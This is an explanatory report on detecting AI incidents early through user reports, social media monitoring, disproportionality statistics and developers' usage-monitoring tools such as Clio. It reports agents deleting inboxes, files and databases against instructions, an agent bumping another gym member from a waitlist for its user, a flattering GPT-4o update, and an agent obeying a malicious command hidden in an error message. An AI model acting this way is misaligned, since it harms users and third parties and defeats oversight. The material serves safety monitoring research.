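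Some victims, like the police in Philadelphia, never used the product, so they have no report button to press. They can use OpenAI's public web form if they know to look for it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends that reporting cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy products, because developers can't see how people use downloaded copies of their models. It also recommends making reporting cheaper, because New York's RAISE Act, a new law on advanced AI models, gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

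### Comparing reports with one another

Drug regulators rarely know how many reactions went unreported, so they often look at the mix of reports instead. *Disproportionality analysis* tests whether a particular complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose an authority has 10,000 complaints about coding agents:

| | Data deletion | Other complaints | Total |
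|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other agents | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Data deletion makes up 3% of the reports about the first agent (30 of 1,000) and 1% of the reports about all other agents (90 of 9,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, which here is 3.

A ratio based on a few reports could be a coincidence, so analysts add other conditions. Cutroneo and colleagues list a common set: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the type of complaint were unrelated to the product. This agent accounts for a tenth of all reports, so its expected share of the 120 deletion reports is about 12. It has 30, which gives a chi-square of about 29 with the standard correction for small counts.

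Some analysts also require the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1, as in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*. The ends of the interval are the PRR divided by and multiplied by e^(1.96 × s), where s = √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/90 − 1/9,000), or about 0.21. That makes the factor about 1.5 and the interval 2.0 to 4.5, so the agent also meets this condition. If the authority had received only 100 reports about the agent, three of them about deletion, the PRR would still be 3, but the interval would run from 0.97 to 9.3. The authority would then have too little evidence to flag the agent.

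A PRR of 3 doesn't mean that the agent is three times as likely to delete someone's data, because the table leaves out everyone who used an agent without trouble. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* gives the same reason why reports about drugs can't measure risk. Suppose customers ran three million sessions with this agent and three million with all the others combined. This agent would have 10 deletion reports per million sessions, and the others would have 30. Its PRR is high because its rate of other complaints is even lower compared with the other agents' rate. If the vendor fixed a billing fault and halved the other complaints, the PRR would rise to 5.8 even though deletions hadn't increased.

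The opposite can also happen. If a widely reported failure brought in 300 more deletion reports about a rival agent, the first agent's PRR would fall to 0.7 and the authority would stop flagging it. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking and warn against treating the absence of a flag as proof of safety.

The comparison can also be unfair. Reports of pancreatitis are common for diabetes drugs partly because diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis. Similarly, an agent sold for clearing out old files would attract more complaints about deletion than one sold for writing web pages.

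Cutroneo and colleagues therefore use the method as a first screen, and experts then read the individual reports. For the coding agent, an engineer would check whether the 30 customers had the same version, whether their sessions contain a delete command, and whether some of them reported the same loss twice. The method works best for rare events that a drug is especially likely to cause, and poorly for common ones such as heart attacks. For the same reason, it suits reports like "The agent deleted my folder" but not "The answers have got worse", which people say about every model.

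Disproportionality analysis also needs a pool of comparable reports. A vendor without access to complaints about its competitors could still compare complaints about one version of its agent with those about earlier versions.

### Finding faults in product feedback

Large internet companies have built systems that do some of this automatically. Engineers at Tencent, which runs the Chinese app WeChat, worked with academic colleagues to build iFeedback because monitoring servers misses many faults, including broken buttons and errors in partners' systems. *iFeedback* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of using the tool in tens of online services. To work in real time, the tool counts combinations of words in users' messages, such as "save" with "video", instead of using slower language analysis. A classifier compares recent counts with longer trends to find abnormal periods,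 and the tool groups the messages from those periods so engineers can see what users are complaining about. *Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data* (Chen and Pei, 2024) reports that iFeedback had a precision of 76.2% and a sensitivity of 93.2%.

Word combinations can mislead because users may describe the same fault with different words, such as "save" and "export". SkyNet, the newer system that Chen and Pei built with colleagues at ByteDance, uses a small language model to sort messages by meaning. For a video-sharing platform, it has 360 specific complaint types. It predicts how many complaints of each type are normal at a given time and raises an alert when the number is too high. On a large service, a few hundred people a day may report that they never received a verification code, often because they mistyped their phone number. Complaints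 about uploading files are much rarer, so a smaller rise is enough to trigger an alert. SkyNet groups complaints that fit no known type by similarity, for instance every half hour, and raises an alert when a group is unusually large. It also checks public posts against the feedback.

In a test on ten months of past data from three services, SkyNet raised 2,790 alerts, about nine a day. Developers confirmed 93.0% of them as real problems. SkyNet found 58 of the 62 severe problems on record, about the same share as iFeedback. The two systems ran on different services, so the difference in precision is only suggestive. Because the SkyNet test used past data, it couldn't measure how much sooner engineers would have acted.

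Chen and Pei examined the four severe problems that SkyNet missed. Three had barely changed the number of complaints, including one in an A/B test that only a few users saw. This is a weakness for early warning, since companies test changes on a few users partly to catch faults before they reach everyone else.

A larger study at WeChat, *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found similar exceptions. It analysed 50.4 million messages that users of six services sent in one year. The share that its classifier judged to describe a real problem ranged from 11% in the workplace app to 67% in the main messaging app. These shares are rough, because the classifier found problems in 34% of messages across all six services, whereas researchers who read 10,000 random messages by hand found them in about 56%.

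The main app made users choose a category in several steps before they could write anything. The researchers think this discouraged irrelevant messages, but it presumably discouraged some useful ones too.

The researchers also examined 509 problems that WeChat's engineers had confirmed and linked to user feedback. More severe problems generally drew more reports, but one in the second most severe of five classes drew only 15, while one in the least severe class drew as many as 10,500. Angry or long messages were not reliable signs of severity either. Support engineers said that judging severity usually takes knowledge of the service involved and sometimes a look at the code or logs. A warning system that ranked problems only by the number of reports would have put the one with 15 near the bottom.

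### Why language models are harder

Much of this design would work for an AI product, ideally with a lower threshold for severe complaints, like the one the coding agent's vendor adopted for deleted files. Sorting complaints by type will be less reliable, though. Someone who can't send a photo on WeChat can name the broken function, and everyone with the same fault will describe it in similar terms. But a fault in a language model may give one person a bug in her code and another a strange translation. Software that groups complaints by meaning could put these two complaints in separate groups, each too small to raise an alert. Grouping them by model version or by the time of the answer might work better, if the reports include those details.

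A classifier trained on past complaints may also go out of date sooner for a chatbot than for a service like WeChat. Jiang and colleagues found that the topics of WeChat complaints hardly changed across eight versions of each service in a year. That may not hold for a chatbot that gains the ability to browse the web or spend money, because its users will have new kinds of problems to report.

An engineer who receives a report has to reproduce the fault, which is difficult because a language model can answer the same request differently on each attempt. If a fault appears in one answer out of 100, an engineer who repeats the request 20 times still has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and may conclude that the user was mistaken. A copy of the conversation would show whether the fault occurred, but users will reasonably hesitate to send one that contains medical details or company secrets,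 so a feedback form should let them remove those parts first.

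## What can social media show?

People also complain about AI systems on social media, where an outsider can collect posts about every company's models. Posting doesn't require a report button, so a person harmed by someone else's AI system can report it too. A post can appear within minutes, while the OECD's monitor runs one to four days behind the news. But people also joke, exaggerate, advertise and repeat one another, so a monitor has to discard nearly everything it collects.

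### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for signs that AI systems are acting against their users' wishes or hiding what they do. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from UK AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months of results. The paper defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user does not share. It classes an act that is only covert, or only contrary to what the user wanted, as "scheming-related". This category would include an agent openly deleting files against instructions.

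The Observatory starts with a keyword search. A post must mention AI and contain a word or phrase that suggests misbehaviour ("bypass", "sabotage", "without asking") or alarm ("yikes"). It must also include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because the researchers want to see a transcript of what the AI system did. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search returned about 3.4 million posts.

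A fast, cheap language model then screens the posts. Its instructions favour sensitivity over precision, so it keeps any doubtful post, but it still removed 94.6% of the posts it screened.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the remaining posts and their images and scores the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Its instructions are conservative. If two scores seem to fit, it should choose the lower, and if it can't distinguish scheming from an ordinary mistake, it should assume a mistake. It should also mark down jokes, advertising, role-play and behaviour the user set out to provoke. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than ordinary ones.

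The last step removes duplicates. Software groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that mention the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording overlaps a little. The team then reviewed every group of three or more posts, with some help from Claude. The largest group contained 112 posts about one event, in which an agent deleted emails from the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent.

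| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found by keyword | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

Duplicates are hard to remove reliably. The software had merged six posts about Claude deleting data, but they came from different people with different losses, and the review separated them. The review also split five merged posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, which looks like a mistake. By the paper's descriptions, one of the five is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up about a codebase already on the list, and a third is a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The database deletion also seems to be one that Fortune had covered in July 2025, three months before the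 study period began. A few errors like these barely change a total of 698, but they matter more for early warning, because a system that treats the date of a post as the date of the incident can raise an alert about something months old.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring by having two experts and nine language models rate the same 52 posts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences most heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the best model, Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 against their consensus. The researchers conclude that the model exceeded human agreement, but the comparison favours the model because a consensus of two people is steadier than one person's opinion, and so easier to agree with, and because they chose the best model using the same 52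 posts on which they report its score.

The test also doesn't show how many of the 895 posts were included by mistake. The researchers chose the 52 test posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts in the real stream scores 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 would be wrong, and a test of 52 posts would probably contain no such error. Two experts could estimate the share of mistakes by reading a random hundred of the 895.

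### Did AI agents behave worse?

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the screen rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. The researchers estimated that incidents grew about 47% a month. After they adjusted for both kinds of post, the remaining trend works out at about 27% a month. Increased posting about AI therefore accounts for part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

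None of these comparisons adjusts for how much people were using agents. In *AI Reality Check*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) attributes the rise to OpenClaw, which he says launched publicly on 25 January 2026. In his view, ordinary people gave homemade agents free access to their computers, the agents did damage, and their owners posted about it because such posts were popular. If five times as many people were running agents by March, the count could have risen fivefold without any agent behaving worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues date OpenClaw's release to November 2025 and list several other agent products that came out during the study. They acknowledge that wider use, more capable models, a greater tendency to misbehave, or changes in what people report could explain the rise.

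Newport also attributes a spike around 24 February to people discussing the deleted inbox. Removing duplicates answers part of this objection, because those 112 posts count as one incident. Even if all 112 had remained in the final month's total, subtracting them would still leave 207 incidents, more than three times the first month's figure. But a famous case can also prompt other people to post about their own agents, much as publicity about cerivastatin increased reports for related drugs. Those posts would describe separate incidents, so removing duplicates can't correct for them.

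Some of the posts may be fabricated, since anyone can alter the text on a web page and take a screenshot. A link to a shared conversation is harder to fake because the page is on the chatbot's own site, though it may not show earlier instructions that told the chatbot to play a role. The scoring model checks for signs of hoaxes, and the researchers investigated the background of some incidents. They acknowledge that some fakes may remain and compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report drug reactions that nobody can fully verify. Fakes could explain the rise only if they had also increased, which is possible, since stories about rogue agents were attracting a lot of attention by February.

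Critics also object to the word "scheming". Newport argues that language models have no intentions and write plausible plans without checking them against any rules. Bordoloi, a columnist, argues that the report's language claims more than its data can support. The paper is more cautious than some of the coverage. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, one received an 8 and none a 9, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the worst harms may have resulted from incompetence. An early warning system doesn't have to settle this argument, because a deleted inbox is an AI incident under the OECD definition whatever went on inside the model. Five times as many deleted inboxes would be a problem even if each agent were as reliable as before. Growth in use seems the most likely explanation for much of the rise, but the Observatory's data can't confirm it.

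The figures for summer 2026 are open to the same doubts. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240 incidents, and July was about 28% above that average. Headlines described a surge because July was nearly double June, but June was unusually low on that reading. July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was no higher than the 10.0 a day the Observatory found between 9 February and 12 March. News of the Hugging Face breach may have raised the July figure, as may any changes to the search terms or the scoring model since the spring.

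Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that most caused no significant harm, although the Observatory rated a growing share as more severe. In one case, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised to its user but couldn't restore the other member's position. That member may never have known why they lost it, and the incident became public only because someone else noticed and posted about it.

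The OECD's monitor has since recorded the Observatory's figures as news. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering more than 300 reports from July, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) appears to cover press reports about the first study. If both monitors rose in the same month, someone might think one confirmed the other, although both would be counting the same posts on X.

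### Reddit and GitHub

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader definition of harm, which includes distress and anxiety about AI. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A Gemini model judged about 575,000 of them to concern harm from AI. It then summarised each post, and the researchers used the summaries to build a list of 12 broad categories of harm with 47 subcategories.

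The researchers checked the filter on 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it hadn't, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.97. Those figures imply that 35 of the flagged posts were about AI harm, and that one of the unflagged posts was too. Precision should be roughly the same across the full collection, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts probably aren't about AI harm. They accepted this to miss fewer relevant posts, and expected the later sorting to remove some of the errors.

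The sensitivity is less reliable, because the test used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, while in the full collection unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one. The filter missed one of the 50 unflagged posts tested. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 of the 5.1 million posts it rejected. With about 400,000 correct flags, the sensitivity would be about 0.80. Because this estimate depends on a single missed post, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which puts the sensitivity between about 0.42 and 0.99.

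Ordinary frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts (a post could belong to several). Inaccurate answers accounted for 16% and psychological harm for 14%. The subcategories are more useful to a developer. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms. One user's agent deleted an entire home directory, and another's followed a malicious command hidden in an error message, which let a hacker into the computer. One person watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot. The customers could hardly have reported this, and the chatbot's developer would have had no obvious reason to treat the conversation as an incident.

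Rowe and colleagues say their method shortens detection from months to days. Their best evidence comes from posts by people who had grown attached to a chatbot. Posts expressing grief at losing one jumped within days when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model for good in February 2026. But OpenAI had announced the changes itself, so the posts showed how strongly people felt about an event that was already public. The researchers didn't measure how much sooner their system would detect an unknown problem than another monitor would, or how many false alerts it would raise.

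The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. They derived their categories from all 18 months of posts, so they already had one for lost companions when they plotted the first surge in posts about grief. They chose their 1,000 forums by the share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, so the sample would miss a forum about a product that caused trouble in early 2025 and then disappeared. This makes the growth look steeper than it was.

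A fairer test would be to build the categories from posts written before a known incident, run the system forward a day at a time, and record when it raises an alert. Three incidents would suit this test: the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the Claude server faults of 2025 and the Claude Code changes of spring 2026. All three fall within the study period, and their developers have published the dates.

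A third collection comes mostly from sites used by programmers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. A language model labelled the reports, and the site publishes only those the model labelled with at least 90% confidence. About 17% involve destructive actions such as deleting data. The model rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe. The site describes all of them as reports, not verified events.

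The three collections differ in size (698, 575,000 and 3,607 items) mainly because their creators counted different things, and none of these numbers is an estimate of how many AI incidents happened. GitHub may be the best of the sources for finding a cause. Posts on X usually contain a screenshot and a joking comment, but a good bug report on GitHub includes the software version, the error message and the steps that led to the fault, and the developers often read it.

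### Earthquakes, flu and side effects

Researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people use information from the public and from sensors in emergencies, have compared social media posts with independent records of events. Earthquakes gave the best results. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes a system that collected Japanese tweets containing words such as "earthquake" and "shaking" and used a classifier to keep those about an earthquake happening at that moment. The system detected 96% of the earthquakes that the Japan Meteorological Agency rated at intensity 3 or more, and sent emails faster than the agency broadcast its announcements.

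They treated each tweet as a sensor with a 35% chance of giving a false alarm. If the tweets are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all false alarms is 0.35 to the power *n*, which falls below 1% with five tweets. This works for earthquakes because people in different streets feel the ground move and write about it separately. The 112 posts about the deleted inbox were not independent, because most of their writers were repeating one woman's story. Five posts about five different deleted folders would be much better evidence of a faulty update than a hundred posts about the same folder.

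The US Geological Survey tried the method worldwide. *Twitter earthquake detection* (Earle, Bowden and Guy, 2011) describes a detector that compared the short-term rate of tweets containing "earthquake" with the longer-term average and triggered an alert when the short-term rate jumped. In five months it found 48 earthquakes with only two false triggers, and about three-quarters of the detections came within two minutes. The official catalogue for those months contained 5,175 earthquakes, so the detector missed more than 99% of them. Most of the missed earthquakes affected few people or none, and the Survey already had instruments to record them. A similar monitor for AI incidents would also miss most of them, and there is no equivalent of a seismograph to find the rest.

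Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure, although it used searches instead of public posts. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg and colleagues, 2009) tested 50 million common search queries and kept 45 whose frequency had followed visits to American doctors for flu-like illness. These queries could be used to estimate flu levels with a delay of about a day, while the official figures took one to two weeks. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) later found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point were more than double the official figure.

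Lazer and colleagues suggest two causes. First, Google chose from 50 million queries, so some would match past flu seasons by chance. Its engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could increase flu queries when no more people were ill. The Observatory could have a similar problem if X changed which posts it promotes or if news coverage led more people to call their agent "rogue". Lazer and colleagues noticed Google's error because they had doctors' reports as ground truth, and they found that combining the searches with those slower reports gave better estimates than either alone.

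Drug safety is a closer match for AI incidents, because a side effect, like a bad answer, happens to one person at a time. WEB-RADR, a European project involving regulators, drug companies and universities, tested whether Twitter and Facebook could reveal side effects early. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. They collected more than four million posts from March 2012 to March 2015 about the drugs in their main test, and used software to pick out possible side effects. They then applied disproportionality analysis, including the proportional reporting ratio described earlier, to both the posts and VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side effect reports.

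The researchers tested against 200 known safety signals, mixed with drug and side-effect pairs that had no known link. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a real signal above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across the calculations, social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53, and VigiBase between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, social media gave an alert before the recorded date of the signal in 31 of the 200 cases (16%), compared with 66 (33%) for VigiBase. The researchers advised against doing this kind of broad screening at the expense of other safety work.

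Today's language models interpret posts much better than the software of 2018, which could miss a side effect described in slang, so a repeat of the test might produce better results. But no software can find a reaction that nobody posted about, or determine from a brief complaint whether the drug caused the symptoms.

### Which AI incidents suit social media

These results suggest that social media works best for detecting incidents that are sudden, visible to users, and easy to name. One example is a coding agent that starts wiping folders after an update, especially if many customers install the update on the same day. Another is a chatbot that abruptly begins to flatter everyone. In April 2025, users posted many screenshots of GPT-4o's praise on X, and anyone reading them could see what was wrong.

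Social media was less suited to detecting the Claude server faults of August 2025, because their symptoms were too vague to stand out. It was even less suited to detecting the breach of Hugging Face, which the public could not see.

Slow harms do appear in social media posts. Rowe and colleagues found enough posts about dependence on chatbots to give the topic its own subcategory, but a gradual rise in such posts has no obvious point at which to raise an alert. Their categories covered few harms to society as a whole, and more than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing.

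Privacy and shame keep other incidents off social media. A programmer may not be allowed to post a transcript from work. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending a scammer money may tell no one, let alone post about it under their own name on X. Forums where people use pseudonyms can reveal more of these incidents. Rowe and colleagues found a Reddit user who regretted discussing intrusive thoughts with a chatbot and was terrified that the chats would leak. The WEB-RADR team's *Recommendations for the Use of Social Media in Pharmacovigilance* (van Stekelenborg and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring drugs. It advises against general screening but describes possible value in niches such as the misuse of medicines and their use in pregnancy, which patients may discuss more freely with one another than with a doctor. The equivalent for AI might be forums where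 people swap ways around a model's safeguards, since some of these people describe their methods openly.

The people who post are also not representative of AI users as a whole. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to over-represent technology professionals and coding agents, and to under-represent consumer chatbots and uses in health care or schools. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A fault that mainly affected older patients in a Portuguese hospital could persist for a long time without appearing in either collection.

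### Flooding and lost access

Someone can deliberately cause a false alarm by posting false reports. On 11 September 2014, dozens of Twitter accounts falsely reported an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana, with doctored screenshots of news sites, while residents received text messages warning of toxic fumes. In *The Agency* (2015), the journalist Adrian Chen linked the hoax to a Russian company whose business was running fake accounts.

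Faking an AI incident would be much easier. The Observatory was counting about ten incidents a day in July 2026, so ten convincing forgeries a day would have doubled its count. Duplicate removal catches copies of one story, but a language model can write a different story and transcript for each account, and each would count as a separate incident. A company might do this to damage a rival. Forgeries could also hide a real incident if the people doing triage had to work through hundreds of them first.

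Requiring reports from several unconnected accounts with long histories before issuing an alert would make it harder to trigger a false one deliberately, but it would also delay alerts about real victims who rarely post. For a serious claim, it is probably better to contact the person who posted it and ask for a conversation link or a log file. The developer can also look for the session in its own records, which an outside observatory can't do without the developer's help.

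Outsiders can also lose access to posts. Twitter, now X, announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to the interface researchers used to collect tweets, and Wired reported the next month that large-scale access would start at $42,000 a month. In May 2023, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers relied on. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A project that can collect posts may still be unable to share them. Reward Hacking in the Wild gathers posts from X but leaves them out of its public collection because of X's rules on republishing.

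The Reddit study used an existing crawl of the site, run by an organisation that employs some of the study's authors. Rowe and colleagues are releasing summaries of the posts, which will let others check their categories but not monitor for new incidents. A monitor that depends on one platform should at least record how many posts its searches return each day, so that staff don't mistake reduced access for a drop in incidents.

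## What can usage data show?

A developer can search its own usage records without permission from X or Reddit, and those records include events that no user noticed or would want to report. The records range from counts, such as how many requests failed in the past hour, to the full text of conversations. The counts are easy to collect and show little about any one person. The text can show a fraud while the fraudster is still preparing it, but it also contains medical questions and company secrets.

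### Four things a developer can watch

The most direct method is to run a classifier on each conversation as it happens. If someone asks for help writing malicious software, the classifier can block the answer or flag the account for review. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had identified them through automated safeguards and investigations. A classifier is designed to detect only the kinds of misuse its designers have defined, and if it checks conversations one at a time, it misses patterns spread across many of them.

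Classifiers also flag harmless conversations and miss concerning ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers at the time with Claude's separate ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and job applications, possibly because a résumé's personal details resemble an attempt to track someone. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Claude's ratings can be wrong too, but they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 200 conversations.

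Error and refusal rates are simpler to monitor. They can reveal an outage, or an update that makes a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and the model normally refuses in 2% of them, or 20,000. Chance alone would move that total by about 140, so a rise to 2.1%, or 1,000 more refusals, would be easy to see. The cause would be harder to find, because refusals also rise when more people ask for something forbidden. A fall can also be a bad sign, because users may have found a way around the safeguards.

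Account behaviour includes how much an account is used, when, from where, and whether its requests resemble those of other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. His program always requested a batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. He produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. Spread evenly, that would be three or four batches per account, too few for any account to stand out by volume. However, the repeated format could connect the accounts.

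This kind of monitoring works less well when an attacker uses someone else's account. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. Such activity appears in the records under the legitimate customer's name. A sudden change in that customer's usage might reveal the theft, but a large company's usage changes often.

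The fourth method is to send test questions through the live service continuously. Anthropic promised to do this after its server faults of 2025. It had previously relied on regular tests and on releasing changes to a small group first. Continuous tests detect failures, not misuse, and can miss small failures. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 fresh questions a day and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server where it gets only 60% right, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone moves a 1,000-question score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Detecting it would take about 250,000 questions. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, the expected score falls by 3.2 points, which would probably stand out.

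A check for one specific symptom can be much more sensitive than a general score, but somebody has to know about the symptom first. For example, Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before releasing a change, since Thai letters should almost never appear in an answer to an English question.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic published Clio in December 2024 as a way to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It uses language models to group conversations by meaning, so that staff can study general patterns without reading people's messages. It works in six steps:

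1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants. The model's instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that acts as a position on a map. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions.
3. An algorithm called *k-means* divides the map into a chosen number of clusters. It places that many centres on the map, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
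4. A larger language model reads a sample of answers from each cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Software removes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A language model then removes any whose description still contains private information.
6. A model arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings, so that staff can start with "writing" and work down to something more specific.

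Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the prices of the time, so a developer could afford to do it often. They checked the results in several ways:

| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
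| Does an ordinary conversation end up under the right broad topic? | 19,476 synthetic conversations, 20 topics | 94% correct |
| Does a concerning conversation end up under the right broad topic? | 19,488 synthetic conversations, 18 topics | 84% correct |

The last two results come from an easier task than finding something new. Claude wrote the synthetic conversations, and the researchers gave Clio the correct list of topics to sort its clusters into. A new kind of misuse would not be on such a list. The researchers also ran Clio without the list, but assessed those results qualitatively. They attribute part of the lower score on concerning topics to overlap between topics and to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material.

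Better evidence comes from the misuse that Clio found in practice. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Clio also revealed a group of accounts using the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. The paper shows that Clio can find coordinated misuse, but not how early, because it doesn't report how long the operations had been running.

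Clio is much worse at finding rare events. In the researchers' cost example, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters of about 100 each. If four of those conversations involved a coding agent that deleted a customer's files, they would probably be in clusters about tidying folders or cleaning up code, with descriptions that didn't mention lost files. Asking "Did the assistant do anything the user objected to?" might bring the four together, though probably with many milder complaints. But someone would have to think of that question, so Clio depends partly on what staff expect to go wrong.

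### What followed Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and received the clusters and counts, but did not see the conversations themselves. When such a study finds a category of misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team.

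A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and this is hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The outside teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says staff removed all the results for one of the Oxford questions because they strongly suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

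The same document warns that the tool tends to exaggerate harm. Its instructions favour sensitivity over precision, and when asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. The published accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to judgements about how Claude behaved or how a user felt. Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

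Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, which is an even bigger problem for early detection. If a cluster called "Recover deleted files" doubles in size from one week to the next, the cause may be a faulty agent or just a different grouping of the conversations. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. For a warning system, staff could find a new problem in the clusters, write a classifier for it, and then count the conversations it flags each day.

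### How one influence campaign came to light

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people who have misused their models. The first sign of misuse doesn't always come from usage data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources: its detection tools, the team that enforces its rules, intelligence partners and public information.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries. Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency that appeared to be selling political influence. The agency had registered the sites' addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination that day, and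 that it found the agency's Claude account through continuing investigations into influence operations in the region.

Investigators tied the sites to one operator because they all ran on shared infrastructure with a single identifier. The account also repeatedly asked Claude for the same output format, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article. Each request on its own might have looked like ordinary editing, since people often use chatbots to rewrite news stories. After finding the operation, Anthropic built methods to detect its behaviour.

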